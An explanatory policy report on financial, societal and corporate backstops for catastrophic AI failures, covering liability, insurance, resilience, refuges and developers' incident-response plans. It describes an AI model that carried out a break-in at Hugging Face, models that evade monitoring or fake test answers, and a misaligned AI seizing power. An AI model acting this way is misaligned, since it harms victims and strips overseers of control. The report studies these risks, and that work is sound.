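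**Shared liability** would give AI companies a direct stake in one another's safety. Under Friedman's proposal, the company that caused a catastrophe would pay first, and the other leading developers would cover the rest in proportion to how risky each was. He expects the companies to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on outside audits and setting up mutuals. He would exempt this cooperation from competition law if necessary.

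To guard against carelessness, Friedman prefers making the responsible company spend all its own money before the others pay anything. But he warns that the resulting bankruptcy might scatter the company's staff and technology among less scrupulous owners. The law could instead set a fixed sum at which the others start paying, or treat their payments as loans.

The formula for sharing the bill is a weaker part of the plan. Friedman suggests basing it on computing power, model size and AI revenue, which measure how big a company is rather than how careful it is. Five companies worth $1 trillion each could in theory pay the whole $5 trillion, but only if all of them went bankrupt. The pool might also shrink when people needed it, because investors would probably sell their shares in all five after a disaster that large.

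**Punitive damages** could make a company pay for taking catastrophic risks before a catastrophe leaves it unable to pay. Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million of damage in an accident that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion. Law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal would let a court add about $5 billion, the expected harm from the catastrophe that was risked. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends expanding punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

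Trout replies that this may violate the constitutional right to due process, and that courts would have to guess at the odds. He thinks companies might find good lawyers a better investment than safety. The odds would be hard to estimate for the break-in at Hugging Face, which did little lasting damage, because nobody can say how close it came to something worse. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper.

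A company facing a $5 billion penalty for a near miss would also have a strong reason to hide it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments design liability rules so that companies do not hide or destroy incident data. The report's contributors include insurers, brokers, academics and individual researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

**Catastrophe bonds** raise money from investors who have no other connection to AI. An insurer might raise $1 billion this way and place it in a trust. Investors receive high interest and get their money back unless a defined catastrophe occurs, in which case it is used to pay claims. This cover is expensive because the cash is certain to be available, and such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover against hacking. Some economists hope that the bonds' price would show how dangerous investors think AI is.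 Trout and colleagues doubt this, because investors know far less than developers do. AI Frontiers similarly points to the lack of past losses from which to estimate a price.

The contract must also define "catastrophe". *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over the definition of an "AI incident". The drug company Merck and its insurers had a similar dispute after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They did not settle until January 2024.

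**A state guarantee** formalises a burden governments already carry. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so it may as well promise help beforehand and demand security measures, transparency or fees in exchange. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a guarantee but wait for better data on losses before setting its terms. Both would model the guarantee on the American nuclear scheme rather than on the terrorism insurance programme created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues call the latter a straight subsidy.

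### The nuclear precedent

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would not fully cover nuclear accidents and electricity companies would not build reactors without insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives the current sums.

| Layer | Who pays | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A pool of private insurers, funded by annual premiums | As soon as there are valid claims | $500 million for each site |
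| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | When damage exceeds the first layer | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion altogether |
| Surcharge | The same owners | When a court finds that the first two layers may be too small | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million altogether |
| Beyond the cap | Nobody has promised to pay | Congress must consider whether more relief is necessary | No fixed sum |

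The second layer contains no money until an accident happens, when owners pay an equal "retrospective premium" for each large reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In the last layer, the law commits Congress only to consider further help, although people often describe it as a government guarantee. Europe's Paris Convention requires public money. It combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member states collectively.

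The American scheme paid out quickly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurance staff were ready with money for living expenses by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer.

Its effect on safety is harder to judge. The insurers' engineers inspect plants and recommend improvements. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the companies police one another. When one company didn't heed the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. Trout considers this evidence that insurance and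 peer pressure can improve safety.

But the Act was 22 years old when Three Mile Island failed, and the industry founded the institute only after the accident. Government regulation also became stricter, so nobody can credit the improvement to insurance alone. The fees the government charged for its own indemnity gave operators little reason to take care, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Act caps liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain, however much damage an accident could do.

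The nuclear industry can raise $15 billion because it has 95 reactors to charge. For an AI version to raise as much, five developers would each have to promise $3 billion. They could probably afford that, but the full $16 billion or so would cover only about 0.3% of the $5 trillion in the example.

CSIS adds that there are few reactors, their locations are known and one regulator oversees them, whereas businesses everywhere have built AI models into their operations. One faulty model could injure people through thousands of companies at once. The law would have to specify whether those injuries count as one accident or thousands, and which companies should pay first.

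### How insurers treat AI

Most insurers have not decided whether they cover AI. Trout and colleagues reported that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from older policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't account for it. When a policy's wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the customer.

Insurers have started to remove that ambiguity by excluding AI. Standard American exclusions for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026, and more than 60 insurers have applied to adopt AI exclusions. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of requests, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because an opponent mentioned AI in a lawsuit. Insurers may not use every exclusion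 that regulators approve, however, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. In July 2026 the company that drafts the standard forms confirmed it was also working on exclusions for AI agents.

Insurers mainly fear that many customers will claim at once. Fires at unrelated factories rarely happen on the same day, so premiums from all the owners can pay for the few who have a fire. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at the same time. Insurers also cannot see how their customers use AI, which makes it hard to charge careful customers less.

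Some specialists sell AI insurance. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC requires customers to meet a safety standard for agents, with outside tests every quarter. Advocates of compulsory insurance hope for this kind of inspection, but the coverage is sized for failures like a faulty customer-service agent rather than a catastrophe.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI risks can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop. Their argument is plausible for everyday errors but less convincing for catastrophes, since Trout finds that ordinary policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

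### What OpenAI and Anthropic could pay

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower, according to Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money, perhaps in a captive (an insurer owned by the company it covers). It had raised $60 billion by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so $300 million of cover would be 0.5% of that amount.

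Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, which is five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Both companies can therefore handle large ordinary claims without much insurance. They also limit what business customers can recover from them. OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, except for some intellectual property claims. Under such terms, a hospital that paid $100,000 a year for a model and lost $10 million could recover at most $100,000, or 1% of its losses. The cap does not bind people who did not sign the contract.

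Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its insurance might be insufficient. It warned that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, in National Law Review, quotes the warning but gives no figure for Anthropic's current cover. The warning agrees with what insurers say, although share filings tend to list every conceivable risk.

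### Bounded and unbounded disasters

Money set aside before a bounded disaster can compensate the survivors and limit the economic damage. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed property worth about $42 billion in today's money, but the total cost was about $150 billion, mostly because frightened consumers changed their behaviour. Insurers also stopped covering terrorism, which held up building projects and grounded airlines whose lenders required cover. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers withdrew in the same way.

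After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A permanent loss of control might leave survivors, but no amount of money could restore their control. For such unbounded disasters, insurance, liability and funds can help only through the incentives they create beforehand.

Trout argues that some of those incentives would carry over, because a developer that prevents large but survivable accidents will probably also reduce the risk of extinction. This depends on survivable accidents and extinction having common causes. Better security, for example, would make a model less likely to be stolen or to escape. But a developer could greatly reduce insurance claims for faulty advice or leaked data without learning whether its next model would resist shutdown.

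The government could use the fee on training runs to charge for extinction risk directly, because it collects the fee before any catastrophe occurs. To set the fee, officials would have to put a price on the loss of humanity and multiply it by a probability that experts dispute.

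## Making society able to withstand AI failures

A hospital with paper records and its own generator can keep treating patients during an AI failure, whereas insurance pays out only afterwards and the money can buy only what is still for sale. The hospital can keep working even if nobody has found the AI system responsible, so resilience helps in cases where shutdown capacity does not, such as a stolen model or an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer. It also helps in storms and ordinary power cuts. But resilience does not remove the cause of the failure, so a hostile system that remains at large can attack again.

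### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce the risks of AI. "Capability-modifying" measures change which AI systems exist or who can use them, for example through safety training or restricted access. Adaptation takes the systems and their spread as given and changes the rest of society so that the systems do less harm. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. Preparation gets about 27% of climate finance, according to an OECD estimate cited in the paper.

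They expect the first approach to weaken as AI becomes cheaper. Training GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing power in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams with access to a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

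The framework divides harm from AI into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. The researchers apply the framework to a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

| Link in the chain | What happens | What society can do |
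|---|---|---|
| Use | The group uses AI to find weaknesses in the grid's computers and attack them. | **Avoid:** countries cooperate to track and prosecute cyberterrorists, and agencies search for intruders in the grid's systems. |
| Initial harm | The attack cuts the power or damages equipment. | **Defend:** operators use AI to find and repair weaknesses first, and warn one another of attacks. |
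| Impact | Hospitals and communications fail, and people die. | **Remedy:** hospitals switch to backup power, engineers restart the grid as they have practised, and compensation spreads the cost. |

The benefits of the three steps multiply. Suppose terrorists would otherwise attempt ten attacks a year, each causing a ten-day blackout, for a total of 100 days without power. If avoidance deters half the attacks, defence stops four of the remaining five, and practice shortens the resulting blackout to two days, the total falls to two days. But this assumes that the steps fail independently. If the backup generators run on the same vulnerable software as the grid, one flaw could disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

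Avoidance is prevention under another name, and so is much of defence, which leaves remedies as the clearest backstops.

Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand over important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. They propose that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. The agencies would have to act before they lost their authority and people lost the skills to manage without AI, as Gruetzemacher fears could happen.

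One definition of resilience is a society's capacity to keep adapting, which involves identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. Societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and AI may leave less time. Checking is also difficult, because a society may not know how resilient it is until something fails. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using measurable indicators to estimate resilience before then, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the approach to AI companies and agents.

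### The argument for putting resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic AI risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and reject the view that superintelligence is imminent. They think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models. They therefore want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI proves right.

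The main alternative is what they call nonproliferation, using licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They consider it unenforceable because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it makes society brittle. If everyone relies on a few approved models, one flaw can affect everyone, as when worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if someone steals a restricted model, a country that has relied on the restriction has no other defence ready.

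Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups:

- General protection for society, including a free press and fair labour markets.
- Better knowledge and institutions, through research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government and international cooperation.
- Direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to use AI.
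- Wider distribution of AI and of power over it, through competition, open-weight releases and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens with AI. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. Governments can change course with regulators, but not with open-weight releases, because nobody can recall the copies.

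In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended their position against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on companies. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, relies on the history of computer security. When worms caused billions of dollars of damage, software companies improved their operating systems, tested programs automatically and paid outsiders to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to the internet. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found flaws on a scale that people cannot match, but they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

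They admit that this transition was painful, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk during the next one. They also accept that limiting access to a new model may help in the short run if defenders use the time to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

Governments have done little of this. Kapoor and Narayanan plausibly suggest that this is because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by decree. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find fairer. RAND argues that governments have a more self-interested reason to build resilience, because the ability to manage AI risk may become an important part of competition between countries.

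The historical argument is strongest for software, which a company can fix and send to every customer within days. It is weaker for disease, because nobody can update human immune systems that way. A LessWrong reply, *AI is not normal technology*, stresses biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. A capable AI system might also invent new methods when defenders block the old ones, which the worms of the 2000s did not do.

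### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

Events in 2026 tested whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source developers use its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Progress now depended on how fast people could check the flaws, report them to the software's developers and repair them, rather than on how fast they could find them.

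The security expert Bruce Schneier was pleased that Project Glasswing was finding so much, but objected that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings in the public record as of November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the record had grown by nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

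The comparison by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, makes the project look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public record covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. It omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products. Microsoft alone fixed more than 5,100 flaws between January and November 2026, or about 460 a month, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. The 13 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) credits AI tools for the increase. Large companies can evidently repair flaws at the new pace, while small open-source teams are falling behind.

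The number of repairs is also a poor measure of safety. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers had exploited. Quickly repairing the few hundred flaws that attackers are most likely to exploit would protect people more than repairing thousands of others.

Finding software flaws has become cheap. In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The model produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The search cost about $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per attack, according to the 6 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). OpenAI is reporting the flaws to Linux developers, but an attacker with a comparable model could run the same search.

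Repairs reach users more slowly. Anthropic had reported another Linux flaw that let attackers take over some servers remotely, without logging in. Developers published a four-line repair in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, still lacked it on 31 October. During such a gap, attackers can study the published repair to find the flaw.

The largest investments go to this later stage. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into Lightwell, which adapts repairs to the older software versions that companies still use. Lightwell fixed more than 400 flaws in Java software in its first months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Its early adopters include Citi, Goldman Sachs and Visa, which could already afford good security.

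In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyberdefence at organisations with less money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the programme offers AI tools, training and technical help to American essential services, such as water and power suppliers, before expanding abroad. Much of the support is subsidised access to OpenAI's own products, so the cost to the company may be well below $1 billion. A small water company will also need someone with time to install security fixes.

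### Keeping power, payments and hospitals running by hand

Some attacks will succeed anyway, so essential services need a way to work without the affected computers. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by taking over the grid's control systems. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, which took between one and six hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual switches and the staff knew how to use them. A utility that had removed the switches or dismissed the crews to save money would have taken much longer to restore power.

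Restarting a whole national grid is harder, because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators have to keep some stations that can start without outside power and practise connecting the others in the right order. Bernardi and colleagues recommend such drills and backup power for hospitals.

People need a way to pay that does not depend on the network. Swedes rarely use cash, but in its 2024 civil defence brochure Sweden advised every household to keep enough for at least a week. This costs the state almost nothing, but it helps only if shops can still open their tills and work out prices.

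For hospitals, the main cost of preparing for AI failures is staff time. If 2,000 clinical staff each spent four hours a year practising with paper records and manual prescriptions, the practice would cost $400,000 a year at $50 an hour. Practice will matter more as experienced staff retire, because their successors may never have worked without AI.

### Biological defences and food

To prevent attacks with diseases designed using AI, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. If such a disease were released, people would need protection that works before anyone has identified it. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he lists protective equipment, cleaner indoor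 air and medical treatments, and prefers defences that do not depend on which pathogen is involved.

Reusable respirators are a good example, because they filter particles whatever disease the particles carry. Buying $30 respirators for 10 million essential workers would cost $300 million. Those workers could then keep power, water and food available while others stayed at home. Someone would also have to store the respirators, fit them properly and replace old filters.

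Drugs take longer but could end the emergency. Red Queen Bio, a start-up that uses AI to design antibody drugs against new pathogens, has raised $36 million, including a $15 million first round led by OpenAI, according to Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News*. The AI Safety Fund, an industry-backed programme, gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, including one at the California Institute of Technology that uses AI to detect proteins designed to imitate biological threats (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Neither effort has yet been tested in a real outbreak.

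Food could run short if an AI failure stopped transport, fuel or fertiliser production. Stored grain is the simplest protection. A person can live for a while on about 600 grams of grain a day, so a country of 10 million people would need 540,000 tonnes for 90 days. At $300 a tonne, this would cost $162 million, or about $16 per person, not including storage. The grain would have to be stored close to the people who need it, since lorries might not be running.

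Grain reserves would not be enough if farming failed for years. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed foods that don't depend on normal harvests, such as mushrooms grown on wood and bacteria fed on natural gas. They were planning mainly for disasters that block sunlight, such as a nuclear winter. Several of their foods need working factories, which an AI catastrophe might shut down. If the sun still shone, restoring fertiliser supplies and farming with simpler tools would probably feed more people than these foods would.

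### What the OpenAI Foundation has promised and paid

The OpenAI Foundation is the richest organisation to have made AI resilience one of its main purposes. It has announced much more funding than it has paid out.

| Date | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All grants paid | $7.6 million |
| 2025 | All grants paid, to more than 200 organisations | About $41 million |
| October 2025 | Pledge for health and AI resilience together, with no deadline | $25 billion |
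| March 2026 | Planned spending on all programmes over the next year | At least $1 billion |
| About June 2026 | AI resilience grants that the foundation was finalising | More than $130 million |

Almost none of the 2025 money can have gone to AI resilience. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that $40.5 million went to 208 nonprofits under an earlier programme for community organisations, which is nearly the whole total.

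The $130 million is about 0.5% of the $25 billion pledge. The OpenAI Foundation said it would announce the recipients soon, but on 1 October its home page still showed Zaremba's essay as the latest news on resilience and listed no grants. It is unclear how much of the money has reached anyone. The programme was only a few months old when he wrote, and careful grant-making takes time, so the slow start does not prove that the foundation will break its pledge. Its progress would be easier to judge if the $25 billion had a deadline.

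The programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, but only part of it would provide backstops. Work on model safety is mostly prevention, and research on how chatbots affect teenagers has a different purpose. But Zaremba intends to help organisations that cannot afford strong cyber defences, which would fill a gap that Lightwell leaves.

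The foundation's wealth is also poorly suited to an emergency. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that its $167 billion at the end of 2025 consisted of $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to $26.8 billion in additional shares. Those shares would probably collapse in value if OpenAI caused a catastrophe, so the foundation would do better to sell some and pay for masks, generators or repairs while the company is doing well.

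### Refuges and the Lifeboat Foundation

If the damage is so severe that no services can be kept running, the aim becomes keeping some people alive. Proposals for doing this vary widely in how many people they could save.

| Last resort | Where it could help | Who would survive because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote land or a private bunker | A period of unrest, a long blackout or an epidemic | The owners and their guests |
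| A public refuge with trained staff | An epidemic or collapse that kills nearly everyone outside | A few hundred people, and their descendants if they can rebuild |
| A self-sufficient space colony | The destruction of human life on Earth by something that cannot reach the colony | The colonists |
| A misaligned AI with better traits | A takeover by an AI system that nobody can stop | Possibly everyone, but without control over their future |

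The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that early Anthropic staff had looked at remote land. A remote refuge is an understandable idea for people who take catastrophic risk seriously, and it might get a small group through a few bad months, but it would not help anyone else. It could also leave the people who build AI with less to lose from a disaster than everyone else.

A public refuge for 100 people would hold about one in 80 million of those now alive, so its value depends almost entirely on whether the survivors could restart civilisation. They would need seeds, tools, medical skills and probably contact with other groups. In *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), the philosopher Nick Beckstead doubted that specially built refuges would often determine whether humanity recovers, because submarines, government bunkers and isolated communities already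 offer some of the same protection.

A refuge would work best against an engineered epidemic, because isolation stops infection and the danger eventually passes. Staff would have to live there in shifts for years, since they would need to be inside before the disease arrived. A refuge would work least well against a hostile AI system, which could wait indefinitely and might find the refuge from satellite images, purchase records or the heat it gives off.

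The Lifeboat Foundation, an American nonprofit, takes the lifeboat comparison most literally. It promotes defences against dangerous technologies, including engineered viruses and AI, and proposes self-sustaining space colonies in case those defences fail. Its AIShield is a programme against "unfriendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human welfare, not equipment that could block an attack. Designing friendly AI would prevent a failure rather than help society withstand one. No space colony exists. The first ones would depend on supplies from Earth for a long time, and an AI system that could take over Earth's computers might also reach a colony's by radio.

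### Making a takeover less terrible

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers in *Project Ideas* (2024) what people could still influence if a misaligned AI system was going to gain power. Some misaligned systems would be much worse for people than others, so developers could try to make the worst kinds less likely.

The clearest trait to avoid is spite, the desire to frustrate what others want. An indifferent system may harm people when they are in its way, but a spiteful one would harm them even if doing so set back its other goals.

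It would also help if the system valued each additional share of the world's resources less than the one before. Suppose it had a 60% chance of winning everything in a war with humanity. If it valued every unit of resources equally, it would accept no guaranteed share below 60%. If it valued resources in proportion to their square root, a guaranteed 36% would be as good as the gamble, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. People could then offer it a much smaller share in return for peace. This matters only while people still have a chance of winning, since a system certain of victory has no reason to bargain.

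After a complete takeover, survival might depend on the AI system caring at least a little about what people want. Treating people well could use very little of its resources, because the solar system is a tiny part of the universe that an advanced AI could reach. Even slight concern might therefore be enough for it to leave them a pleasant place to live. It would probably still watch them to make sure they never became rivals. Forethought also suggests that an AI system with a sense of fairness might treat people better if they had treated AI systems well.

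To encourage such traits, researchers would study how training data and methods shape a model's general character. For example, they could check whether models become more spiteful if they train only on games in which one player's gain is another's loss. It may be easier to train a model not to be spiteful than to train it to reliably accept human correction. As a last resort, a developer could train several models in somewhat different ways, test each for the desired traits and release the best.

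Forethought's author calls that last step a "hail-mary" and sees a large chance that it will fail, because models might work out what the tests are for and fake the right answers. Ordinary fine-tuning has a related weakness, since developers can train a model to behave kindly in situations they can create, but they can't create one in which it has taken over. The author would much prefer aligned AI to any of these plans. The research might still contribute to alignment, because the same experiments could show how to make models accept correction. That makes it easier to justify than a bunker, which is useful only in a catastrophe.

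## What AI companies' safety policies provide for when prevention fails

A hospital can prepare to work without AI, but only the developer can stop a model running on the developer's own machines. The leading developers have published detailed policies on catastrophic risk, mostly about deciding whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release. The passages on what to do after a failure are short and appear mainly in documents the companies wrote to comply with the law.

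### Voluntary policies and legal frameworks

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had one, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. No Chinese company was on the list, but Chinese providers have the national guidelines on emergencies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on the voluntary policies.

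Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have two documents each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026, is voluntary. The company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law. Anthropic says this framework covers sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents.

OpenAI's voluntary document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its legal one is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's public summary under the European code of practice. When OpenAI published the legal document on 28 May 2026, it said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). But the *Frontier Governance Framework* contains the fuller public account of what OpenAI does after something has gone wrong.

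### From a test result to a decision

Under OpenAI's legal framework, staff run automated tests as proxies for dangerous abilities before releasing a model. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the next risk tier, but a high score does not prove that it has, so staff then look for more evidence, for example by asking human experts to probe the model. They then make an overall judgement, without a fixed formula.

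The process leans towards caution in two ways. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools or prompting may later bring out more. It has also sometimes treated a model as dangerous because OpenAI could not rule out the danger.

Staff next choose safeguards to suit the tier and estimate the risk that remains. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added more safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff record their reasons and foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold.

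For loss of control, the tiers are as follows.

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | It completes complex tasks, though less well than an expert. It deceives people only in narrow tests that push it to do so. |
| 2 | It works about as well as an expert on long projects. It can reliably avoid detection by several kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning. |
| 3 | It outperforms the best experts on most complex projects. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect, or rule out, that it is evading human control. |

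A Tier 3 model can hide what it is doing and might also hide how capable it is, so a reassuring test result would be weak evidence that a model is below Tier 3. OpenAI would have to act on suspicion, and it does not say how much is enough. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

The last step on this route is a decision not to release the model, which may not be enough because a Tier 3 model would already be running inside the company while staff decided what to do with it. OpenAI applies the process to released models and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the danger is that they might get around oversight. OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

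If OpenAI later has good reason to think its justification for accepting a risk no longer holds, it reassesses the risk and, for models under the EU's AI Act, updates a report. This rule is sensible for slow changes, such as customers finding new uses for a model. If a model is already breaking into other computers, OpenAI has to rely on a different document.

### What the companies would do after a failure

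OpenAI summarises its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in little more than a page. The company may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams then investigate, contain the incident if necessary and look for the root cause. Finally, staff check whether the law requires a report to the authorities and decide whether to tell anyone else.

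These steps are sound and close to what emergency planners recommend. But the summary does not mention drills, set a time limit for stopping a system, or name anyone who may order a shutdown. The framework had been public for a month when OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged the alert of 27 June. The company did not promise to specify who may stop a run until after the break-in.

Anthropic's voluntary policy contains no response plan for loss of control. In it, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The company expects to meet this standard itself and reports on it in Risk Reports every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier models, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. These deadlines are meant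 to keep the public informed and would not help contain a model that had already escaped.

In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic committed to writing procedures for incidents such as an attack on its model weights, and to running exercises to practise them. The list of governance commitments in version 3.4 includes neither, though Anthropic may well still hold exercises.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
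|---|---|---|
| Is there a response plan for loss of control? | Not in the voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers responses to safety incidents. | Yes, as part of a general plan for AI safety incidents. |
| Who may order a shutdown? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development and release. The policy has no separate rule for emergencies. | Response teams may contain an incident. The framework does not say who has the final word. |
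| Do staff rehearse it? | Version 2.2 promised exercises, but version 3.4 does not. | The framework mentions security tests but no drills for a loss of control. |
| Who outside the company hears of it? | The public, through Risk Reports, and the authorities where the law requires it. | The authorities where the law requires it, and others if OpenAI thinks it advisable. |
| Is it binding? | The policy is voluntary. California can enforce the compliance framework. | California can enforce the legal framework. |

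The companies have planned more concretely for failures of the filters that stop users from misusing a model than for loss of control. According to Anthropic (2026), the company planned in October 2024 to respond rapidly to "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting around those filters. Staff would fix the gap or, if they could not do so at once, change the model's standing instructions as a temporary measure. They would then retrain the filters on the new technique and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. Developers see jailbreaks all the time, which probably explains why these plans are more developed.

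xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was more explicit about shutdown in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, including one caused by loss of control, xAI would alert law enforcement. It would also temporarily shut down a system if leaving it on would make the catastrophe much more likely.

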